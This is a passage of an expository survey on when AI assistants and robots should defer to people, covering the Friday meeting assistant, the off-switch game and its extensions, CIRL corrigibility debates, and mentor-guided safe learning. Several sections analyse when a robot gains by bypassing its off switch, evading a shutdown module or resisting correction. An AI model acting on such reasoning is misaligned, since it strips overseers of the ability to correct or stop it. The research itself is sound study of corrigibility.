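| Asks and waits as long as it takes | H | 4 |
| Asks, then decides at three if there is no reply | H(5)A | 14 |
| Asks, postpones at three if there is no reply, asks again, then decides at ten past | H(5) D H(10) A | 16 |

Asking without a time limit is worse than not asking. The researcher's answer is always correct, but the average loss from waiting for it is 16, mostly because on rare days she takes a long time to reply. With a time limit, the assistant gets her answer half the time and otherwise uses its own guess, and the average loss is 14.

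If she hasn't replied by three, the assistant does better to postpone the meeting than to guess. Guessing is worth 8. She has a 75% chance of answering in the next ten minutes, so postponing is worth an average of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 − 5 = 12. Including the half of cases in which she replies at once, the average is 16. If the assistant postponed the meeting before asking, it would average only 13.5, because it would lose 5 to the delay even on days when she was about to answer.

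### When to stop waiting, and how often to postpone

The example also shows when an assistant should take a decision back. At three o'clock, waiting another five minutes gives an even chance of improving the decision from 8 to 20, an expected gain of 6, but the delay causes a loss of 8, so the assistant should decide now. Scerri and colleagues prove that, in general, the assistant should take back control if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own.

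Some assistants should therefore wait indefinitely. If every five minutes of delay added a fixed penalty of 4, it would always be worth waiting another five minutes, however long the user had already been silent. Friday needed time limits because the penalty for keeping people waiting grows faster the longer they wait.

Postponing is worthwhile if it does more good than harm, and it tends to help most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. In the example, it adds 2 to the average. If the researcher replied in nine periods out of ten, it would add only about 0.4, because the assistant would rarely need the extra time. If she replied in one period out of ten, the assistant would do better to guess at three than to postpone, because the delay would probably bring no answer.

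If she is still silent at ten past three and a second delay also subtracts 5, postponing is worth 12 and deciding is worth 8, so the assistant should postpone again. The same reasoning applies to every later delay, so a program that treats each delay as the first might postpone a meeting almost 50 times. But people mind the second delay more than the first. If the second one subtracts 10, postponing is worth only 7, and the assistant should make the decision itself.

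Planning ahead also favours one long postponement over several short ones. Suppose a five-minute postponement carries a penalty of 4. Two in a row would delay the meeting by the same ten minutes as one long postponement, but the assistant's expected value at three o'clock would be 11 instead of 12.

Scerri and colleagues prove that for any number of postponements, some combination of penalties, reply times and decision qualities makes exactly that number optimal. So an assistant can't rely on one strategy for every situation, and longer strategies aren't always better than shorter ones.

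### Friday's second design

The researchers rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP without hidden states. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, described by the time left, the user's location, any reply and any earlier delays. The program calculated the best action for every state in advance, so it could switch strategies when the user left her office and became harder to reach. The model also included a penalty for contacting her, which was higher for a phone message than for a window on her screen. The penalty for another postponement grew with the number already made, and from the fourth onwards it was infinite.

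Before looking at the program's choices, the researchers estimated what simple strategies would be worth, using rough figures for reply times and costs. These are four of their six cases:

| Meeting and user's location | Decides alone | Asks and waits | Asks, then decides | Asks, postpones, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
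| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10^12 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10^17 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and they show little more than that the agent should never choose those options. The last row is more informative because it shows that when many people are waiting and the user is hard to reach, asking the user adds nothing to what Friday can achieve alone.

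The program's choices largely matched these estimates. After asking, it never waited indefinitely for an answer, and it generally kept the final decision for itself. If we ignore the postponements it often made before asking, its choices matched exactly in all but one case. But both calculations rest on similar assumptions about users, so their agreement shows only that the program carried out the theory, not that the assumptions were right.

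The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. People made the rest, so they still intervened often. The assistants also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. The software picked the speaker in five of the seven auctions, and a person picked in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

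Auctions varied so little that the full program was unnecessary. The researchers replaced it with three lines of code that waited for the group's leader to choose and, if he did not, chose for him. In three auctions replayed from the logs, the short version stopped with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, while the full program stopped with 25%, 14% and 29% left.

According to Scerri and colleagues, the new Friday never repeated any of the four failures. A heavy penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting made it ask before cancelling, and it chose one long delay over many short ones. Its remaining mistakes were typically asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about delayed meetings because the assistants announced the delays.

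This is good evidence that the second design was better than the first in that office, but weaker evidence for the method in general, since the builders were among the users and no other group tried both versions. The researchers also say they couldn't determine whether the decisions were optimal, because users' opinions are subjective.

The assistants had social effects that the calculation left out. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday judged them late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had lost privacy, because Friday posted their location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about autonomy, privacy and social norms in a later retrospective, *Electric Elves*. The team had set out to study how software agents coordinate with one another, and the retrospective describes those three issues as unanticipated.

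### Why the assistant asks most when postponing has a middling price

Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. They expected some change, but as the penalty increased, the count rose and then fell. Friday asked most when the penalty was moderate and acted on its own more when it was very low or very high. They describe this as a new finding.

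The value of information explains the pattern. Suppose there is an even chance that the user will be late. If she is late and Friday hasn't postponed the meeting, the group loses 10, so the average loss from doing nothing is 5. A postponement causes a loss of c whether or not she is late. If Friday had advance information on whether she would be late, it would postpone only when she would be, and the average loss would be c/2.

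When c, the penalty for a postponement, is 1, Friday postpones the meeting without asking, and her answer would save only 0.5. When c is 9, Friday leaves the meeting where it is, and her answer would again save only 0.5. When c is 5, the two actions are equally good, and her answer would save 2.5. If the penalty for asking is 1, Friday should therefore ask only when c is between 2 and 8.

The count also rose and fell when the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but it fell for a different reason. When the penalty was very high, Friday decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow reply. An assistant may therefore ask rarely because it is confident or because it is short of time.

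These counts weight every state equally, including those Friday would hardly ever reach, so they don't measure how often a user would be interrupted. They show that small changes to the estimates made little difference near the settings in actual use. Elsewhere, a small change to one estimate, especially the value of holding the meeting without the user, could sharply alter Friday's behaviour.

To see whether long strategies are useful outside meetings, the researchers generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of them, the best strategy involved handing over control more than once. When waiting did almost no harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back. Longer strategies were useful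 mainly when the harm from waiting was between these extremes.

### Limits that users set

Some users wanted guarantees as well as good average performance. A user might know that she always answers when she is in her office, or that she never wants a meeting at lunchtime, but she couldn't be expected to express this as a probability or a utility. The researchers therefore gave users a tool for stating constraints, which can forbid or require an action or a situation. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to noon. Others required it to ask them before doing anything else in certain situations.

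The program enforces these rules by working backwards. If the constraints rule out every action in a state, that state becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it. The program first avoids everything forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and only then maximizes expected utility. Scerri and colleagues prove that if the program marks a state as safe, following its plan from that state has zero probability of breaking a prohibition.

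That guarantee depends on how accurately the program lists what each action can lead to. If a user forbids every action except asking, and then doesn't answer, her colleagues are again left waiting in the meeting room with no news. A constraint can never raise expected utility as the program calculates it, because it only removes options. It helps when the user knows something that the program's figures leave out, or when she would rather accept more interruptions than risk one bad surprise.

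Combining all the users' constraints gave ten distinct rules. They ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states in one version of the meeting problem and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the rest from about 3.3 to 2.5. The program also found its plan 28% faster, or 53% faster in the largest version tested. Even with all ten rules, the program had many strategies to choose from, so the rules could not have replaced the calculation.

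### Assistants built on language models

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that today's agents need the same kind of reasoning. Their example is a large language model assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It might be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. It has to ask for confirmation often enough to avoid doing things the user didn't want, but not so often that it is hardly worth having.

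They propose that transfer-of-control strategies could determine when such an agent acts, asks for information, seeks permission or hands back control. The agent would need estimates of how its tools might fail, whether it could undo an action, what it has permission to do, and whether the person is available. Users could set limits on its tools, its resources and the scope of its task without approving every step. The software should also record who is responsible for what, so that when a step fails, the agent tells the people relying on it instead of just rerunning the model.

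Mirsky and colleagues report no test of this proposal. They warn that guarantees proved for a formal model may not hold if the agent misreads an instruction or a tool does something unexpected. Estimating the four quantities would also be harder than it was for Friday, which applied this reasoning to only four kinds of decision. The researchers could observe how long users took to answer each kind. A general assistant may face an unfamiliar decision and have no record of how good its own judgement is or how soon the user will reply.

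Mirsky and colleagues add that handing over a decision doesn't help if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. Friday's program treated any reply as correct. The off-switch game examines a related assumption, that a machine unsure of what a person wants should let that person decide.

Scerri and colleagues suggest that an assistant could sometimes make a reversible decision at once and let the user overturn it later. This would spare the others the wait in the three o'clock example, provided nobody acted on the wrong answer in the meantime. They also note that their model treats each decision separately. A user who receives many requests at once is less likely to answer any promptly, as Waymo's remote staff found when its cars stopped in a blackout.

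## The off-switch game: deferring to a person who knows what they want

Friday asked its user about meetings because she knew whether she would attend. A person also knows what she wants, which no location tracker can reveal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this gives a machine a reason to let her switch it off.

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off, so disabling its off switch helps it succeed, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a different robot, which pursues whatever its owner wants but is unsure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it misjudged what she wants.

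### One action and three choices

A gardening robot is considering whether to cut down an old apple tree. If the owner would like more light, felling the tree is worth 10 to her. If she is fond of the tree, felling it is worth −8. The robot gives the first case a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Call the true value U. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a value of U;
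- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- announce its plan and wait, after which the owner either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Felling the tree is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, so a robot that had to decide alone would do it. If the robot waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she lets it go ahead only when she wants the light. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, a gain of 3.2.

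In general, an owner who never errs obtains U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. A robot on its own can only choose whichever is better on average. So

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. This is exactly the value of perfect information about U. If the robot could learn U before choosing, it would act when U was positive and switch itself off when it wasn't, which is what the owner does for it. By Good's theorem, the gain can't be negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

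The gain is also the smaller of G and L, where G is what the good cases contribute to the average (here 6) and L is what the bad cases take away (here 3.2). This follows because E[max(U, 0)] is G and E[U] is G − L, so the gain is G − max(G − L, 0). Deferring gains L if the robot would otherwise act, because the owner prevents the bad fellings, and G if it would otherwise switch itself off, because she permits the good ones.

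The argument works only because the owner's decision depends on U. If a faulty cable cut the robot's power half the time, whatever she wanted, waiting would be worth 1.4, and the robot would do better to act at once. In ordinary planning problems, an agent can replace an uncertain reward with its average and lose nothing, because it will never learn more about the reward. Here the average is 2.8, and a robot that planned with that figure alone would have no reason to wait.

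### When the owner makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether she wants the tree felled or not. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 35%. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that she wants the tree felled | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
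|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% of the time |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

When the robot is 99% certain, deferring even to a perfect owner gains it only 0.08, so a trivial drawback to asking would cancel the gain. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs, and even then it gains nothing.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Five numbers are enough: the probability p that acting is good, its average benefit g when it is good, its average harm h when it is bad, and the probabilities r₁ and r₂ that the person decides correctly in each case. Then

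value of deferring = p × r₁ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × h

(The statement of their main theorem has a misprint in the second term, but the proof gives it correctly.)

By this formula, deferring is never worse than acting if the owner's only mistake is to approve fellings she will regret. Even if she approves everything, the robot gets 2.8, just as it would alone. Only needless stops can make deferring worse. If she never approves a bad felling but stops more than 53% of good ones, the robot should ignore her. So a robot that is inclined to act has a reason to bypass overcautious people but not careless ones, which is uncomfortable in a design meant for safety.

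Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the owner approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β makes her decisions more random. At β = 5, she approves felling a tree 88% of the time when it is a good idea and 17% of the time when it is a bad one, so deferring is worth about 4.7. At β = 20, deferring is worth about 2.5, and the robot should act without deferring to her.

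If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they found that

gain from deferring = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the owner's chance of approving rises with U, and an override is any decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the owner's decisions follow her interests, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides happened at random, like power cuts. Their example of a negative total is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing that.

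Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty about what its owner wants matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty, as a designer might do to secure deference, strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A robot usually has to choose which of many possible jobs to propose, and if it disregards evidence about what the owner wants, it will propose jobs she doesn't want.

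### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. In the garden, though, the robot may have noticed that the tree is rotten. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side its own private observations and proves that the robot should sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational person.

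In one example, an assistant program has code that would delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
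| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1 over the four combinations of version and code. The best plan available to them is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, which happens half the time, and to ask only about modern code. This yields an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

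If the assistant could also tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, some optimal plan has it always defer. They also prove that if the person can tell the assistant everything she has observed, some optimal plan has it never defer.

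Between these extremes, informing the person better can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the user sees only the first digit. The assistant's best plan is then to ask every time, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole version number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her more messages can also reduce deference, as long as it still can't tell her everything.

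Garber and colleagues argue that this matters even though the optimal plan is by definition the best for the user, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. For instance, she might mind a program running on her computer without her permission. They acknowledge that they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

### A robot that learns from her choices

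In the games so far, the robot's beliefs about the person are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them from a message. A cook lists pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter and says which of each pair she prefers. From her list, the robot estimates how much she would enjoy any given amount, with a margin of error. It then chooses between her usual recipe and a new one, or leaves the choice to her. Her judgement is slightly noisy, so she sometimes picks the worse of two similar risottos.

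| | Robot certain of her tastes | Robot uncertain of her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as deciding | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

This agrees with the earlier results. Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as someone trying to minimize her own utility, which is a strange way to model a person. The calculation still holds, because with only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

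Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 such encounters, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Robots that also kept a margin of error sometimes did, with similar results for all three methods of calculating it. The first result was inevitable because a robot with no margin of error counts as certain, so the simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't test it.

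"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that designers should avoid machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty, since such systems risk disabling their own off switches. This goes further than the proof, because the game defines a robot that decides for itself as having disabled its switch. A real program that never asks may still stop when someone cuts the power. The paper also assumes that the robot and the person start with the same beliefs about her tastes and how noisy her choices are, which it says is unlikely in practice.

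Asking must also not reduce the payoff by much. If sending a message reduces it at all, a robot that is certain will decide for itself, even when the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalize a robot for asking. The gardening robot, at 60%, would still ask if doing so reduced the payoff by up to 3.2.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's preferences, but only she knows them. A machine is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) show that small changes to three assumptions of the original game can produce a machine that resists correction. The assumptions are that the game is played once, that the person is rational and that her feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave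 warn against expecting the formal results to hold for real systems.

Other machines can also give a machine reason not to wait. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines that would each defer when alone still defer when they interact. Suppose two rival countries each have such a machine, and each machine expects the other to act without asking a person. Waiting may then give the rival an advantage, so both machines may act without asking.

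### A robot that starts from the wrong beliefs

The robot calculates the gain from deferring with its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the gardening robot's designers accidentally made the robot certain that the owner wants more light, and it believes that she makes one mistake in a hundred. It values acting at 10 and deferring at 9.9, so it cuts down the tree. Acting is worth 2.8 under the correct probabilities, and deferring is worth 5.9.

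In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a case in which such an error is catastrophic. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person orders. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does.

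An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey. If engineers hard-code the robot to stop when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This plan is worth 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order would take effect, the average becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot do so, including the sound ones, so nobody gains anything. Carey also tried setting the reward for shutting down to exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on. That worked if avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if it left the robot slightly better off, for example by providing spare parts from the dismantled switch.

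None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot updates correctly from correct beliefs. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong, but such a robot may obey only when nothing has gone wrong. A trial period, in which the robot follows orders and checks whether its model predicts them, would catch some errors. If the model doesn't predict the orders, the robot would keep following them. But if the robot can't distinguish two actions, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either, it will pass the check and then do harm.

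In reply, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though it grants that some are more fragile than others. Carey agrees that some part of the system has to work, but he would rather rely on a small shutdown module that engineers can verify than on every probability and value in the robot. That seems the better choice for a last resort. But the rest of the robot must also have no incentive to get around the module, and Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

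### When the robot has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their game is limited because the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her use of the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide. The gardening robot could bypass its switch, watch the owner for a week and find out for certain how she feels about the tree. That would be worth 6, the same as deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes. If she makes one mistake in ten, deferring is worth only 5.08, so watching is better unless it reduces the payoff by more than 0.92.

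Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. Suppose an AI thinks one of three sets of values is correct. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong, leaving even odds on the other two. Suppose also that a compromise between those two would score 40 out of 100, while the programmers, who know which set is correct, would reach 60 without the AI. If those are the only options, the AI should let them switch it off. But if it can avoid shutdown, learn which values are correct and then score 95, it should resist. A capable AI would foresee this from the start, so it might resist before it had learned anything.

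Permanent uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem. If the AI could learn nothing about which values are correct from what people do, it couldn't learn anything from their use of the switch either, and it would have no reason to defer to them. It would act on the average of the possibilities instead.

Defenders of the approach reply that if the AI learns the person's values correctly, its resistance benefits her. In the garden example, she keeps the tree only if she loves it. On this view, resistance does harm only when the AI's starting beliefs exclude the truth or lead it to misread the evidence, so the objection reduces to Carey's. Arbital largely accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that programmers want an off switch because they can't write starting beliefs that reliably lead to the right values, and that they would hardly need one if they could.

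Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. Its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether it should make paperclips at all, so it might consult people about the colour but wouldn't treat their horror at the paperclips as a reason to stop.

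Another defence is that no real machine will learn everything about what people want, so some reason to defer will remain. But the table of error rates shows that this reason can become very small long before the machine is certain. Uncertainty may still be a useful temporary safeguard while machines have much to learn and people can correct them easily. Arbital's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is informal and concerns AI capable enough to foresee what it will learn.

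### Deferring for other reasons

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown: making it uncertain, making it indifferent to being switched off, or having it act as though that will never happen. The review also reports a debate over whether deference that comes from uncertainty is desirable or a flaw. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, Milli and colleagues showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that obeys every order. Carey gives examples of what happens when the robot infers wrongly.

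Several later proposals do not rely on the robot being uncertain about its goal. Elliott Thornley proposes giving an agent no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown even if it is certain what it wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible, and the task itself. It claims to prove that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game, and that the probability of violations over many rounds is bounded, even if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly.

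In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and uses rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile. The original off-switch game is a special case with one step. The agent learns to defer when risks are high and to act alone when it is safe, which spares people unnecessary interruptions. But it could make mistakes that can't be undone while it is still learning which situations are risky.

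## Learning from a mentor where mistakes cannot be undone

Many learning programs improve by trial and error, which works only when they can recover from their mistakes. If an agent runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in every round, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. An untried action might turn out very well or be catastrophic, and an agent that can learn only by trying it can't tell which beforehand. They therefore give the agent a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. To decide when to ask, the agent can work out from its own beliefs what an answer would be worth, or it can ask whenever a case differs too much from those the mentor has already handled.

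### Asking when the answer is worth more than the query

A hospital program has one bag of blood and a patient whose blood type it doesn't know. Suppose there are two equally common types, which don't mix. A matching transfusion is worth 100 and a mismatched one 0. Saline is safe for everyone but does less good than matching blood, so it is worth 60. Without more information, the transfusion is worth 50 on average, so the program should give saline.

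Asking a nurse for the patient's type is worth 20, because half the time the program would switch to the transfusion and gain 40.

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, extend this calculation to agents that make a series of decisions. Their agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, or how much its human operator values the results. It gives a probability to each possible version of the world. Write b for these beliefs and b′ for the beliefs it would hold after hearing answer o to query q. Then

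gain(q, o) = V(new policy | b′) − V(old policy | b′)

expected gain(q) = Σₒ P(o) × gain(q, o)

Here V is a policy's average long-run value, and each policy is the best one under the beliefs the agent held when choosing it. The formula uses the new beliefs to value both policies because an answer can be useful even when it is bad news. The nurse's reply may make a patient's prospects look worse, but it still helps if it leads the program to choose a better treatment.

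The agent picks the query with the largest expected gain minus its cost, and asks only if the result is positive. Cohn and colleagues prove that this is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one query in its present state and never changes its policy after hearing the answer. They call the gain *myopic* because the calculation covers only the next query, although it includes the answer's effect on every later action.

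The experiments tested the method in two small simulated worlds: a tree in which two moves lead to one of four end points, and a nine-square grid with a goal and two penalty squares. The table shows how much one query improved the agent's reward on average.

| What the agent asks about | World | Random query | Query with the highest expected gain | Best fixed query in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
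| Where an action leads | Tree | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 |
| Where an action leads | Grid | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| The reward in one state | Tree | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 |
| The reward in one state | Grid | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 |

The method did nearly as well as the best fixed query. For queries about actions in the grid, it chose a square on the best route where a wrong step would do the most damage.

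The researchers drew the simulated worlds from the agent's own prior (the probabilities it starts with), so these tests could not show what happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong. A hospital program that wrongly started out 99.9% sure of a match would value asking at only 0.06 and transfuse without asking, much as the gardening robot with the wrong beliefs cut down the tree.

Looking one query ahead can also make an agent ask too few questions. Suppose the bag has lost its label as well. Learning only the patient's type or only the bag's type leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each query alone has an expected gain of zero and the program never asks. The two answers together would have an expected gain of 20, or 10 after subtracting 5 for each query. Like the contractor's two facts, they are complements. The program could treat the pair as one query, but it would then have to choose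 both questions before getting either answer.

In other cases the agent overvalues a query because it would have learned something useful later anyway. In the tree, it calculated a gain of 0.0212 from a query. When the researchers then gave it the answer to one random query for free, its own query turned out to have added only 0.0164, or 0.0121 with two free answers. At a query cost of 0.018, the agent would have asked when it shouldn't have.

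Cohn and colleagues suggest that the agent wait to ask if no possible answer would change its next action. In the grid, waiting raised the average gain of questions about actions from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could first see which penalty square it had come near. Waiting made no difference to questions about rewards, which were already useful for choosing a route at the start.

### Counting the chance of survival

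Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. In their model, the agent sees an input in each of T rounds, then either acts or queries the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore a product:

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

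The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs minus the agent's chance. Learning theory usually adds up payoffs, and counts a learner as successful if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds might do very well by that standard, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving them all is about one in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, since otherwise it could just ask every time.

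The agent never observes the payoffs. A hospital can see whether a patient died, but not how likely that was, so the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply those answers to new cases, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. For any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

If the agent uses the mentor's answer from a similar case, the added risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the cases. Suppose a program decides which patients should get a blood thinner, based on a clotting test scored from 0 to 100. Patients with low scores may die of a clot without the drug, and patients with high scores may bleed to death with it. If L is one percentage point of risk per point of score, copying the doctor's decision for a patient whose score is three points away adds at most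 three percentage points of risk.

### Why a few queries may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent must in general either keep asking for help or face almost certain catastrophe. More precisely, if the share of time steps on which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

To see why, suppose the program will see a million patients but can ask the mentor about only 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the range of scores is divided into 31,623 narrow sections, and a coin toss for each section decides whether the right choice there is to treat or to withhold the drug. The wrong choice is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges. The risk then changes gradually with the score, as local generalization requires, but the mentor's answer about one section gives no information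 about any other.

The program never asks about at least 30,623 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It makes about 484,000 mistakes. Each adds, on average, less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, but together they leave the program only about a 2% chance of avoiding one. A doctor who knows how every coin landed never causes a catastrophe.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of rounds. If there were only 500 sections, the program could ask about each one. If there were a million, each mistake would do so little harm that a program that always guessed would survive about 88% of the time. In the proof, the number of sections grows with T but stays between these limits, so the agent's chance of survival falls to zero. The agent fails even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance.

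No real doctor switches between giving and withholding treatment thousands of times as the score rises. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible mentor, so a positive result has to assume simpler behaviour from the mentor.

### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

The second theorem in the same paper shows that regret and the share of queries can both approach zero under these assumptions:

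- The mentor follows one fixed rule, which need not be the best one, and answers within the round.
- The agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's, and there is a finite list of actions.
- The set of rules has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes a hostile opponent can force on the best possible learner. Alternatively, it has a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that no small range of inputs is far likelier than it would be if they were spread evenly.
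- Local generalization holds, though the agent doesn't need to know L.
- The agent can measure how far a new input is from earlier ones, and it knows T.

The VC dimension of a set of rules for choosing between two actions is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "treat below a certain score" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule treats the higher of two scores without also treating the lower.

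The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar cases. Hedge gives every rule a weight and reduces the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. Suppose the doctor treats patients who score below 60, and the program starts with equal weights on cut-offs of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The program counts a new patient as familiar if their score is within five points of a recorded patient's score and the doctor's choice for that recorded patient matches the action the program now proposes.

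1. The first patient scores 30. The program draws a rule at random according to the weights and gets the cut-off of 40, so it proposes to treat. It has no records, so it asks. The doctor treats the patient, and the program records this.
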